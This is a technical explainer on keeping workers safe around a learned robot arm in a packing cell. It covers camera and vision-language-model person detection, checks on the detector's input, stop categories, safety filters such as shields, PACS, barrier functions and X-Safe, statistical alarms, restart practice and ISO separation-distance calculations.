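Two systems monitor the table. The fast one compares each image with one taken at the start of the movement to detect anything that has appeared since, and confirms the detection with depth measurements from the same camera. The slow one uses a vision-language model with half a billion parameters to determine whether the new object is a person. The researchers prompt the model with "How many human hands do you see in this image?" The arm steers around the object if the answer is zero and holds still if it is one or more. The researchers ask for a number because a model this small tended to give the same label for every image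 when forced to choose between two.

The model runs on a local computer and returns a result in under half a second. Two larger models accessed over the internet took roughly ten times as long. If a hand enters just after the camera takes a picture, the latest classification remains "object" until the next result arrives.

The researchers therefore let each verdict lose its force with age. The system keeps a belief *b*, between 0 and 1, that the intruder is a person. After a verdict sets it to *b*₁, it drifts back towards a cautious default *b*₀:

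*b*(*t*) = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀) e^(−*λt*)

The constant *λ* sets the rate of drift. As *b* rises, the arm keeps further away. The arm may pass close by just after an "object" verdict, but the distance it keeps then grows until the next verdict.

On the real arm, the researchers compared ageing verdicts with two simpler rules. When the system always assumed a person, a box left in the path blocked the arm permanently. When it used the latest verdict, the arm finished all six deliveries, but in one the gripper ended up inside the detected outline of the box after the fast system had lost track of the box for four control steps. With ageing verdicts, the arm stayed clear of the box in all three runs and completed two deliveries, though three runs are too few to prove much. In a larger simulated comparison, ageing was significantly safer than using the latest verdict, but the difference disappeared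 when both rules had the same fixed extra margin.

There is even less evidence on recognition. The researchers used 20 images, half of which showed a hand or forearm reaching in. All three models detected the person in all ten of those images, but one of the larger models also raised false alarms on empty scenes. With only ten images of people, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had also used the same 20 images to choose the question and the small model, so the results probably overstate how well the models detect people.

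In a broader test, *EgoSafetyBench* (2026), vision-language models had trouble detecting specific hazards, and misleading visual cues led them to make mistakes. The test uses 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint and labelled every half second, including some with routine activity that only looks alarming.

For now, these models suit questions that don't need a fast answer, such as whether an object that has been on the table for several seconds is a box. The August paper reaches much the same conclusion and leaves moving intruders to the fast system. In the packing cell, the scanner does that job.

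### What makes people hard to detect

An average miss rate can hide poor detection in specific conditions. Suppose a worker crouches in one entry out of 50, and the camera network misses 5% of crouching workers. If it never misses a standing worker, its overall miss rate is only one entry in 1,000. Testing it on thousands more standing people would not reveal the problem. The designer needs a separate miss rate for each condition that makes people hard to detect.

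Partly visible bodies are the most relevant condition for a packing cell, because people reach in. The model that counts hands does not count a forearm whose hand is out of view, and the August study did not test that case separately. According to SICK, a time-of-flight camera captures the whole length of an arm that enters its view from the side, but may capture only the fingertips of an arm stretched towards it.

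Some misses come from ordinary software rules around the network, and the fast system in the August preprint has three of them:

- It compares each image with a picture from the start of the movement, so a person who is already there becomes part of the background.
- It takes anything touching the top edge of the image for the robot's own arm, which would include a person leaning in from that side.
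- It ignores anything whose centre lies outside the work area, even if a hand is inside.

Retraining a network would not repair any of these.

Whether a sensor detects people who are lying down or hidden from view depends largely on where it is mounted. SICK recommends that the protective field start no more than 200 mm above the floor, so that the camera detects somebody lying down. A person standing between the field and a wall can go undetected if the field is too low to include the upper body. The robot's arm can also block a single camera's view of the person the arm is about to hit. A second camera on the other side of the packing cell would help with this, and with detecting workers behind stacks of boxes.

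Lighting and clothing affect even sensors that supply their own light. The SICK camera was tested as immune to ambient light up to 3,000 lux, but full sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux. Strong spotlights and retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source, can impair detection. Safety vests have retroreflective strips, so they belong in the test programme. Dark clothing has only a small effect. At 2 m, the typical random error per pixel is ±12 mm for a surface that reflects only 4% of the light and ±2 mm for a fully reflective one. A colour camera has more trouble with clothing that matches the background, such as a cardboard-coloured jacket in front of boxes. A detector that looks for skin colour, like the one the August researchers used to time their system, would presumably not react to a gloved hand.

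SICK restricts the camera to non-public areas where only instructed adults are present. The rating therefore does not cover a child on a factory tour, whether or not the camera would detect the child.

For learned monitors, such limits are often unknown. The August researchers state that they have not established how reliability varies with the person, viewpoint, lighting and occlusion (how much of the person is hidden). Their trials included only one person, who was one of the researchers. An equipment maker can print "hand: 1 m" on a data sheet because somebody has tested that limit under fixed conditions. Buyers of a learned detector should ask for equivalent test results.

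### Checking the detector's own input

A network returns an answer for any image, including a black one. The monitor therefore needs to check the image itself, and it should stop the arm if a check fails.

Dirt and blocked lenses are the easiest problems to handle. According to SICK, its camera tolerates even contamination of up to 20% on the front screens without losing detection capability. If contamination is heavy, the camera reports an error and switches off all its safety outputs.

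The same camera can also monitor a known background. The designer teaches it the shape of a fixed surface, such as the floor, and it switches off its safety output when the measured distances no longer match. A person who blocks its view of the surface stops the machine, and the camera doesn't need to recognise them as a person. SICK notes that this function can also detect dirt on the screens. The arm runs only while the camera can measure the expected surface, which is a much stronger condition than running as long as nobody has been detected. Designers can add a similar check to a colour camera by fixing markers to the floor or far wall, although the check would miss a person who covers none of them.

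Old images are more dangerous, because a camera that froze while the cell was empty will keep showing it as empty. The usual remedy is to number and timestamp every image, and to stop the arm if the number fails to advance or the image is too old. At ten images a second, an age limit of 0.2 seconds would be reasonable.

Such checks are easy to get wrong. In the August preprint, the software timestamped each verdict when the model finished its answer instead of when the camera took the image. The software therefore treated every verdict as newer than it was, and after an "object" verdict the arm kept less distance than it should have. A separate check was supposed to halt the arm if there was no verdict, but it could never trigger because the program started with the verdict set to "object".

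Other faults in the same system also reduced protection. The system counted an unreadable answer as zero hands, and if the monitoring program hit an error, the arm kept using the previous verdict. The researchers disclose these faults and describe the timing and start-up faults as one-line fixes, but they had not made the fixes before the reported runs. A designer can find most such faults in an afternoon by unplugging the camera, freezing the video and feeding the software nonsense, and checking each time whether the arm stops.

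Unfamiliar scenes are the hardest to check for. A common method compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is again hard to set. If the check rejects one normal image in 1,000, it stops the packing cell 36 times an hour. To cause only one false stop per shift, it can reject at most one normal image in 288,000, and a check that lenient may let many unfamiliar scenes through.

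Asking a vision-language model to spot anything odd is an unreliable alternative. When the August researchers put a large black equipment box in the workspace, their model classified the scene as safe, even after they changed the question to explicitly forbid any foreign object. They tested only one object, but detecting it was the model's task.

Input checks also cannot catch errors the network makes on a good image. A sharp, recent picture of a familiar cell passes every check even if the network mistakes a crouching worker in it for a box.

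## Choosing the intervention: stop, slow down or correct the movement

Once the monitor has detected a person, it has to make the arm safe. Stopping is the most dependable way to do this, but people enter the packing cell ten times an hour, and every full stop takes time away from packing. Researchers have therefore developed software that slows the arm or changes its movement instead. Some of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, which holds only if its assumptions about the person, the sensors and the arm are true.

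### The three stop categories

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which differ in when the motors lose power:

| Stop category | How the arm stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts motor power at once and the mechanical brakes stop each joint | Off |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then the controller cuts their power | Off |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and then hold it still | On |

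Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, so it suits faults in the control system. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's arms use it when they exceed a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the controller develops a fault. However, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path and swing towards somebody beside it. Stopping this way also strains the brakes. In *Stop Category*, Rainbow Robotics, another robot maker, advises against category 0 unless it is unavoidable.

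In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path while it brakes. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, lists category 1 as the default for the input that a scanner would normally connect to. The controller cuts the power after about one second. The input works only in automatic mode, so a technician who switches to manual mode to clear a jam has to rely on the hand-held enabling switch instead.

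Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, which covers the company's motor drives, states that the controlled braking in a category 1 stop is not safety-relevant. If the braking fails on such a drive, the designer can count only on the power cut that follows. With a one-second delay, the packing arm could travel a metre at full speed before losing power, and the brakes would still have to stop it. The designer must either allow for this distance or choose a drive that monitors the braking and cuts power early if the arm fails to slow down.

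A category 2 stop leaves the arm powered, so the arm can continue as soon as the area is clear. This suits short, frequent visits by people, but a control fault could set the arm moving while somebody is next to it. Category 2 therefore needs a monitored standstill that cuts the power if the arm moves. It is not allowed for an emergency stop, because an emergency stop is meant to remove power.

The designer also has to consider the gripper when the arm is holding a load. Brakes lock the joints after a power cut, but a vacuum gripper will drop its box if its pump shuts down with the arm. A separate power supply for the pump prevents this, as does a gripper held closed by springs. The 2025 robot standard covers normal stops, such as one at the end of a shift, and IBF Solutions gives the example that the robot should not release its load unintentionally. An abrupt category 0 stop can also shake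 a heavy box loose, so categories 1 and 2 are usually better for a loaded arm. After a stop of any category, the arm may be pinning someone's hand against the table, so the crew needs a way to free the hand.

According to Schneider Electric, the choice of stop category depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. For the packing cell, a reasonable choice is category 2 with a monitored standstill for the protective stop, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 0 if either fails. All three leave a fixed arm in a safe state, but a legged robot may fall when it loses power.

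### Slowing down with safety-rated functions

An arm can also slow down before anyone is close enough to require a stop. Universal Robots arms have two sets of safety limits, Normal and Reduced, and a safety input switches between them. In the packing cell, the scanner could have an outer field that switches the arm to its reduced limits and an inner field that stops it. At 250 mm/s instead of 1 m/s, the arm has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy and, with the same braking, stops in one sixteenth of the distance.

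This method slows the arm even when it is moving away from the person. Software that takes account of where the person is and where the arm is about to go can intervene less often. So far, it mostly runs on research computers with no stated PFH.

### Making sure that the arm can always stop

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff describe a shield, a program between a learned policy and the robot arm that allows a movement only if the arm could still stop in time afterwards. They tested it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error.

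The network outputs new target positions for the joints every 200 ms. Every 4 ms, the shield does the following:

1. It plans the next short step towards the target, followed by a full stop along the same path.
2. It calculates the space that the arm could sweep through before coming to rest.
3. It calculates all the space that any part of the person could reach in that time, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
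4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise the arm carries out the stop that the shield verified in the previous cycle.

Reachability analysis calculates everything a system could reach. The proof that the shield works is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and takes each further step only if a verified stop follows that step. If a check fails, the arm can therefore still use a stop that has already been verified, whatever the network outputs.

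The drawback of stopping is that the arm has to keep clear of a large region around each hand, because a hand can move 60 cm during a 0.3-second stop. Faster braking shrinks this region. Thumm and Althoff allowed the stopping manoeuvre five times the acceleration of normal movement.

The researchers tested the shield in simulation with a six-joint arm at a table and a recording of a person who walks up and uses a wrench. When the arm had to reach random targets, the unshielded network caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of runs. The shielded network caused none, and both reached the target about 65% of the time. In about 10% of runs, the person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers count as a safe collision. The shield guarantees that the arm stands still before any contact, but it can't rule out contact.

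In a second test, the person blocked the direct route. By the end of training, the unshielded network still collided in about a quarter of runs and had not learned to reach the target. The shielded network learned to go around the person, because collisions no longer ended its practice runs early. Both tests used the same recording, shifted by up to 20 cm and one second, so they show that the program works but not that real people stay within its assumptions.

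### Braking along a learned policy's path

Many current policies output a chunk of actions instead of a single target. A shield that handles one target at a time has to stop the robot at each target or skip some. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to chunks. Its filter, PACS, works with diffusion policies, which produce movements from random noise, and with the closely related flow-matching networks described earlier.

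PACS joins the next few actions of a chunk into one smooth trajectory that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. It can check up to 1,000 times a second whether the arm could still stop along that trajectory. If a check fails, the arm brakes without leaving the path and resumes when a later check passes. In simulated tests, planning through the whole chunk raised the success rate by 28 percentage points compared with handling one action at a time.

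For tasks that require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, PACS limits the arm's kinetic energy instead of requiring the arm to stop. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could clamp, and 0.001 joules near an eye. If the moving part of the arm acts like a mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 3 cm/s.

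Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real arm in three tasks. The arm sorted blocks while a person took some of them away, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They ran each combination of task and policy 30 times. On average, the policies succeeded in 79% of runs without the filter and in 80% with it. Without the filter, the arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and at least once in every run. It was never in an unsafe state with the filter.

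"Unsafe" here means that harmful contact was possible under worst-case assumptions, so the unfiltered arm was not hitting someone 56% of the time. PACS enforces the same condition that the researchers used to count violations. Its record of zero violations is therefore good evidence that the software works as designed, but weak evidence that its assumptions about people are right.

### Choosing the nearest safe action

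A reactive filter steers the arm away from danger instead of braking it on its path. The best-known method uses a control barrier function. Let *h* be the distance between arm and person minus the smallest distance allowed, so that *h* is positive while the arm is far enough away. A command *u* is acceptable if

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

Here *x* is the state of the arm and the person, *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The distance may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as *h* approaches zero. If the inequality holds at all times, *h* never falls below its starting value times e^(−*αt*), so it never reaches zero.

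Among the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_policy‖² subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

With *α* = 2 per second and a worker standing still, the packing arm may approach at up to 1 m/s when *h* is 50 cm and at up to 20 cm/s when *h* is 10 cm. The inequality doesn't restrict sideways movement, so the arm can go round the worker.

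Now suppose the worker's hand moves towards the arm at 2 m/s. At *h* = 50 cm, the arm already has to retreat at 1 m/s, its top speed. If the hand gets any closer, no command the arm can carry out satisfies the inequality, and the guarantee is lost. The designer therefore has to prove that an acceptable command always exists. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-Safe* that candidate barrier functions lack this proof. An arm bolted to a table can't keep retreating from somebody who keeps coming, so it is more realistic to guarantee that the arm will have stopped before any contact.

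Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a barrier filter. In the block-sorting task on the real arm, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter. In three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table, the average success rate was 69% when PACS required a standstill, 72% when it allowed gentle contact, 70% with PACS's safety checks switched off, and 4% with the barrier filter.

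These figures measure completed tasks, not protection. They come from the team that developed PACS and cover only one barrier filter, so a better-tuned one might do much better than 4%. But the difference on the real arm, 11 runs out of 30, is too large to be explained by chance.

### How overrides affect the policy

The results probably differ because learned policies cope badly with unfamiliar situations. People usually record the training demonstrations without a safety filter, so if the filter later pushes the arm 20 cm to the side, the cameras show a view that may not be in the training data. The policy's next chunk of actions is then unpredictable and may also need correcting, which can push the arm further off course. Römer and colleagues plotted the gripper's positions in the sorting task and found that the barrier filter had often moved it to places the demonstrations did not cover,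 and the policy struggled to recover.

Repeated corrections by the safety filter are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. People nearby can't anticipate the arm's movements when the filter keeps overriding the policy, and the filter must successfully correct each new unsafe action.

Braking along the path avoids unfamiliar positions, but it changes the timing. The policies in the real-arm tests couldn't detect the change in timing directly, because their only inputs were the current camera images and joint angles. π0.7, the policy described earlier, receives a few seconds of camera history, so a long standstill could be unfamiliar to it. A standstill may do little harm when the history is short. The simulated policies received the last two time steps, and their success rate fell by only one percentage point when PACS required a standstill.

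The rest of the scene can also change while the robot is stopped. A worker may take away the box the arm was reaching for, or put a hand where the box was.

Another remedy is to train the policy with the filter on, as Thumm and Althoff did and as Beaudin and colleagues recommend for future work. The policy then learns what happens after an intervention. It may also come to rely on the filter, so nobody should run it without one. In the *HABIT* experiments described earlier, a policy that learned from operators who paused for people still frequently hit people, so adding pauses to the demonstrations is not a safe substitute.

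### Restricting the available actions

X-Safe, the filter that Beaudin and colleagues developed, leaves the direction of an action alone and shortens it where necessary. It works with joint angles, so each possible posture of the arm is one point in a space with as many dimensions as the arm has joints. Around the current posture, the software looks for a region that is almost free of collisions:

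1. It picks 1,024 random postures, adds some around the intended movement, and checks all of them for collisions in a simulator.
2. If too many collide, it finds the points where free space ends and cuts off the part of the region beyond them.
3. It repeats this up to 12 times, until a statistical test passes.

If the policy's action could take the arm outside this region, the software scales the action down. If the test never passes, the arm moves towards the middle of the best region found so far.

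Let *P* be the region and *C* the set of postures that are really free of collisions. The guarantee is

Pr[ vol(*P* \ *C*) / vol(*P*) > *ε* ] ≤ *δ*

With the researchers' settings, *ε* = 0.02 and *δ* = 0.005, there is at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of the postures in the region collide. For a sequence of *n* actions, this limit is multiplied by *n*, so it reaches 25% for a chunk of 50. The guarantee assumes that postures are picked at random from the region, but a policy that reaches into a box doesn't pick at random and may head for the few postures that collide. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable and found fewer collisions than it predicts, but they call for wider tests.

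The experiments may also have used too few samples for the full guarantee to apply. The guarantee requires at least 2 log(1/*δ*) / (*ετ*²) samples, where *τ* is a setting of the statistical test, here 0.5. With natural logarithms, that is about 2,100 samples, twice as many as the researchers used.

The results are still good. In 200 simulated runs per method, an arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. RAIL is an earlier filter that uses reachability analysis.

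| Method | Successful runs | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73% | 31% |
| RAIL | 53% | 0.8% |
| X-Safe | 66% | 0.04% or less |

On a real arm with an obstacle in its way, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 52% of 25 runs but hit something in all 25. With X-Safe, the same policy succeeded in 44% of 25 runs and hit nothing, but successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. With no collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could still be up to 11% per run, at 95% confidence.

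In the failed runs, the filter's fallback repeatedly moved the arm away from the obstacle and the policy moved it back, a cycle engineers call a livelock. When the researchers replaced the fallback with a stop in the simulated task, the arm got stuck near obstacles and success fell from 66% to 44%.

X-Safe covers only obstacles that are still or nearly still, and Beaudin and colleagues leave safety around people to future work. In the packing cell, it could protect the table and the boxes but not the workers.

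### Alarms with a statistical guarantee

A monitor can also look for signs that the robot no longer behaves as it did when its developers tested it. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, developed an alarm of this kind with a statistical guarantee. It uses a learned function *B* that rates how close the robot is to leaving a permitted region. *B* is never negative, is at least 1 outside the region, and should not rise on average from one step to the next:

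E[ *B*(*x*ₜ₊₁) | *x*ₜ ] ≤ *B*(*x*ₜ)

If this inequality holds everywhere, the chance of ever leaving the region is at most the starting value of *B*. Unlike a control barrier function, *B* is not used to select commands.

A learned *B* may be wrong, or the robot may change after training, so the monitor tests the inequality while the robot runs. It keeps a score *M* that starts at 1:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ × (1 + *λ*ₜ [*B*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *B*(*x*ₜ)])

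The factor *λ*ₜ works like the stake in a bet that *B* will rise. The monitor sets it using only earlier steps, and never below zero. If *B* doesn't rise on average, *M* doesn't grow on average either, and the chance that *M* ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, the false-alarm rate that the designer accepts. For *α* = 0.1, the alarm threshold is 10.

Cao and colleagues tested the alarm in simulation on π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7, in three tabletop tasks. They introduced six faults, four of which distorted the direction of the arm's commands and two of which pushed the gripper with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. They ran each fault from ten starting positions per task, for a total of 180 faulty runs. When the alarm went off, the arm received a zero-motion command and its brakes locked.

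Without the stop, the arm left the permitted region in 83 of the 180 runs. With it, the arm left in 19. Of these 19 runs, seven had the 25-newton push, ten had commands turned by 137° or 180°, and two had commands turned by 90°. The researchers attribute late or missing alarms mostly to the arm leaving within 35 to 39 steps (just under two seconds at 20 steps per second), before enough evidence had built up.

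A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee on false alarms. The arm left the region in 19 faulty runs when the threshold started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end of the run. That threshold allows false alarms in up to 27% of runs instead of 10%, though none occurred in 30 fault-free runs. The arm left the region in 40 faulty runs with a constant threshold of 10, and in 65 with a threshold that started much higher.

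The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, and protecting people requires a limit on misses. The tests involved no people, and "unsafe" meant leaving a box-shaped workspace. The inputs to *B* were the positions and movements of the robot and the objects, so a person walking in might not affect it. Two seconds would also be far too long, since the packing arm can travel two metres in that time. The alarm is better suited to catching a miscalibrated joint or a similar fault before it causes harm.

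Other learned monitors are designed to keep the task from failing. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) predicts whether a policy is about to fail by scoring whether the target object is in view, looks familiar and is in a good position to grip. When failure looks likely, it adjusts the action. This raised success on two real tasks from 20–25% to 100%. But none of the scores depends on where people are, so an action that TAIL-Safe rates as safe could still make the robot hit a worker's hand.

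In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) trained a network to predict collisions. Their monitor leaves low-risk actions unchanged, corrects moderately risky ones and hands control to a recovery policy when the risk is high. With a simulated arm, it cut the collision rate from 70% to zero. The rate fell less in a maze task, from 59% to 29%, and in a larger maze, from 65% to 41%. The method has no formal guarantee, so operators can't know in advance which of these results a new robot cell will resemble.

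### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What it guarantees | People's speed | Sensing | Robot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield (Thumm and Althoff) | The arm stands still before contact | No joint of the body exceeds 2 m/s | The position of every body joint, within a fixed error | The arm follows its planned path exactly |
| PACS (Römer and colleagues) | The arm stands still before contact, or hits with limited energy | Known limits on speed and acceleration | Position and speed within fixed errors, with a known delay | The arm's deviation from its path has a known limit |
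| Control barrier function | The distance never falls below the minimum | Measured, or below a known limit | Distance known, with an allowance for errors | The model of the arm's movement is correct, and an acceptable command always exists |
| X-Safe (Beaudin and colleagues) | Few postures in the permitted region collide, with high probability | Does not cover moving people | Position and size of every object | The arm's shape and joint geometry are correct |
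| Statistical alarm (Cao and colleagues) | False alarms stay below a set rate | Not considered | The robot's state at every step | None needed |

The shield's limit on human speed, 2 m/s, comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machinery. Somebody who stumbles or flings out an arm may move faster. The assumption about the robot's arm is easier to satisfy, because engineers can measure how far it strays from its path and add a margin, as PACS does.

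The sensing assumption is the weakest. Every method in the table that covers people requires their position, within some margin of error. If the detector misses somebody completely, the calculation omits that person and the shield lets the arm run at full speed. If the detector misses one entry in 1,000, the proof does not apply to that entry.

One option is to give the shield a safety-rated sensor. Thumm and Althoff note that their method also works with light curtains, although the robot then has to move more cautiously. A light curtain detects only that someone has come in, so the shield must allow for the person being anywhere they could have reached since. The packing cell's scanner would reduce that area, because it also measures where the person's legs are.

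The computer that runs the shield would still need a performance level before the designer could count the shield as a safety function. For the packing cell, it makes more sense to run PACS or a similar filter as an extra layer. If the filter slows the arm early enough, the worker may never come close enough to trigger a protective stop. If the filter fails, the scanner and the safety controller stop the arm.

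### Restarting after a stop

A restart is dangerous if somebody is still in the cell. In its 2025 standard for robot cells, ISO has separate clauses on restart interlocks and resets, on unexpected start-up and on safeguards against unexpected restart. The usual practice is as follows:

- The cell has a restart interlock if a person could be inside undetected.
- The reset button is outside the cell, out of reach from inside, and in a place with a view of the whole area.
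- Pressing it does not move the arm. It only allows the controller to accept a separate start command.

A robot can restart automatically where the sensors would detect a person anywhere in the danger area. The packing cell's scanner covers the floor, but it would not detect a worker who has climbed onto a pallet above the scanner's plane. Unless the designer can rule this out, the cell needs a reset button. If each reset takes 15 seconds and people enter ten times an hour, resets take up two and a half minutes of each hour.

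After a category 0 or 1 stop, someone also has to switch the motors back on. ABB's *What is a safety stop?* says that its robots need only this step to recover. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* reports that the American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, with a reset to the initial state after category 0.

With a learned policy, the software should also discard the rest of the old chunk, because the policy computed it from images taken before the stop. It should then take new images, request a new chunk and start slowly. After a category 0 stop the arm may be off its path, so the new trajectory has to begin at the measured joint positions, not the planned ones.

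If the policy uses past images, the designer must also decide whether the software should clear them after a stop. Clearing them may erase the policy's only record of how far it had got with the task. Keeping them gives the policy several seconds of images of a motionless arm with a person beside it, which its training may never have included. The designer should test both options by interrupting the arm at many different points in the task, including while it is holding a box.

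## Calculating the distance the robot must keep

A protective stop works only if it begins while the person is still far enough away. While the sensor and controller react and the arm brakes, the person keeps walking and the arm keeps moving. The protective separation distance is the sum of these movements, plus allowances for late detection and measurement error by the sensor.

### Adding up the terms

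The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that the current robot standard has absorbed. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, explain it term by term. In slightly simplified symbols, it is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

*v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the arm, and *v*ᵣ is the arm's speed towards the person. *t*ᵣ is the reaction time before braking starts, *t*ₛ is the time the arm then needs to stop, and *B* is the distance it covers while braking. *C*, the reach allowance, is how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

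In the packing cell, the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.15 s, and the arm stops in another 0.30 s. If the arm brakes evenly, it averages 0.5 m/s and travels 0.15 m while braking.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and stopping | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.30) | 0.72 m |
| Arm's travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
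| Arm's braking distance | 0.5 × 0.30 | 0.15 m |
| Reach allowance and position errors | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | | **1.22 m** |

The person's own movement makes up more than half of the total distance. Better brakes therefore shorten both the distance the arm travels while stopping and the time the person has to walk.

With a learned policy, *v*ᵣ has to be the highest permitted speed, directly toward the person. The stopping time must also be the longest possible, probably with the arm stretched out and holding the heaviest box. The safety equipment maker Pilz explains in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* that designers who measure the stopping time use the highest of ten measurements, but ten measurements in an easy posture would reveal little about the longest stopping time.

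### The effect of delay and speed

At full speed, the person and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so each 0.1 s of delay adds 26 cm to the required distance. If the camera system waits 0.2 s for more images to confirm a detection, the distance grows from 1.22 m to 1.74 m. A sensor that is 20 cm less accurate but 0.1 s faster would allow a shorter distance. Kianoush, Savazzi and colleagues (2021) weigh accuracy against delay in this way in *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments*, for a system that locates workers by Wi-Fi, radar and infrared.

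The formula also assumes that detection happens on time. If the camera network needs one more image than the designer allowed for, the arm and the person can end up 26 cm closer than planned, and the late stop counts as a miss.

Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s cuts its stopping time to 0.075 s and its braking distance to less than 1 cm, so the required distance is much shorter:

| Arm speed | Distance | Distance with 0.2 s confirmation |
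|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.22 m | 1.74 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m | 0.98 m |

However, the arm has to finish slowing down before the person comes within 0.61 m. Without image confirmation, reacting and slowing from 1.0 to 0.25 m/s takes 0.375 s, in which the person can walk 60 cm and the arm can travel 29 cm. The arm must therefore start slowing when the person is 1.50 m away. This is 28 cm further than for a single stop, because the system has to react twice. The advantage is that a worker who stays between 0.61 m and 1.50 m away slows the arm without stopping it.

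A controller can also adjust the speed continuously. Solving the formula for the arm's speed gives a limit that Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use as their standard of comparison:

*v*ᵣ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*at*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *at*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

*S* is now the current distance, *a* is the arm's deceleration (3.33 m/s² in the packing cell), and *C* includes all the allowances. The packing arm may move at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.22 m away, 0.75 m/s at 1.00 m, and 0.51 m/s at 0.80 m. At 0.44 m it must stand still.

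### The simpler formula for fixed devices

For fixed devices such as light curtains, the general standard ISO 13855 has a shorter formula, which Ding and colleagues applied to the light curtain at Siemens:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*K* is the person's approach speed and *T* is the total time from detection to standstill. For a device that detects objects at least *d* millimetres wide, with *d* up to 40, *C* is 8(*d* − 14) millimetres. The formula omits the arm's movement because the designer measures *S* from the edge of the space the arm can reach.

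The standard sets *K* at 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand and 1.6 m/s for a walking person. According to Pilz, if the higher speed gives a distance of more than 0.5 m, the designer may recalculate with the lower speed, but must keep at least 0.5 m. In the packing cell, the higher speed gives 1.10 m, so the designer may use the lower one, which gives 0.92 m. Although this is less than 1.22 m, the protected area is larger for most positions of the arm, because the 0.92 m is measured from the limit of the arm's reach.

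The current edition, from 2024, splits *C* into a reaching distance and a supplement for measurement errors and similar effects. For hazards that move, Pilz gives a further term:

*S*_M = *v*₀*T* − (*d*/2)*t*ₘ² + (*a*/2)*t*_c²

In this formula, *v*₀ is the arm's starting speed, *d* its deceleration, *t*ₘ the braking time, *a* its possible acceleration and *t*_c the response time of the control system. An arm already at its top speed cannot accelerate, so *a* is zero and the result for the packing cell is 1.0 × 0.45 − (3.33/2) × 0.30² = 0.30 m. This equals the sum of the arm's two terms in the longer formula, so both methods give a required distance of 1.22 m.

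The acceleration term matters for a slow arm because a learned policy might speed it up just as somebody enters. If the arm can accelerate as hard as it brakes, it can go from 0.25 to 0.75 m/s within the 0.15 s reaction time. The designer may therefore use the shorter distance for 0.25 m/s only if a safety function limits the arm to that speed.

The 2025 robot standard covers the separation distance in a separate binding annex; *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard's changes since 2011. The standard still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which ISO (2024) has withdrawn. Because the reference is dated, only the 2010 edition applies. The cautious course is to calculate the distance with both that edition and its replacement, and keep the larger result.

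### How far someone can reach past the sensor

The reach allowance depends heavily on which part of the body the sensor can detect. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) works through an example for a sensor above a robot, with a total response time of 0.3 s and a position error of 50 mm:

| Smallest object the sensor detects | Reaching distance | Total separation |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
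| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

A sensor that can detect objects as small as 55 mm typically detects an arm from the elbow upwards, so only the forearm and hand can get past it. If the smallest object it can detect is 70 mm, the designer has to allow for a whole outstretched arm. Going from 55 to 70 mm adds almost half a metre to the separation, while going from 70 to 200 mm adds only 13 cm.

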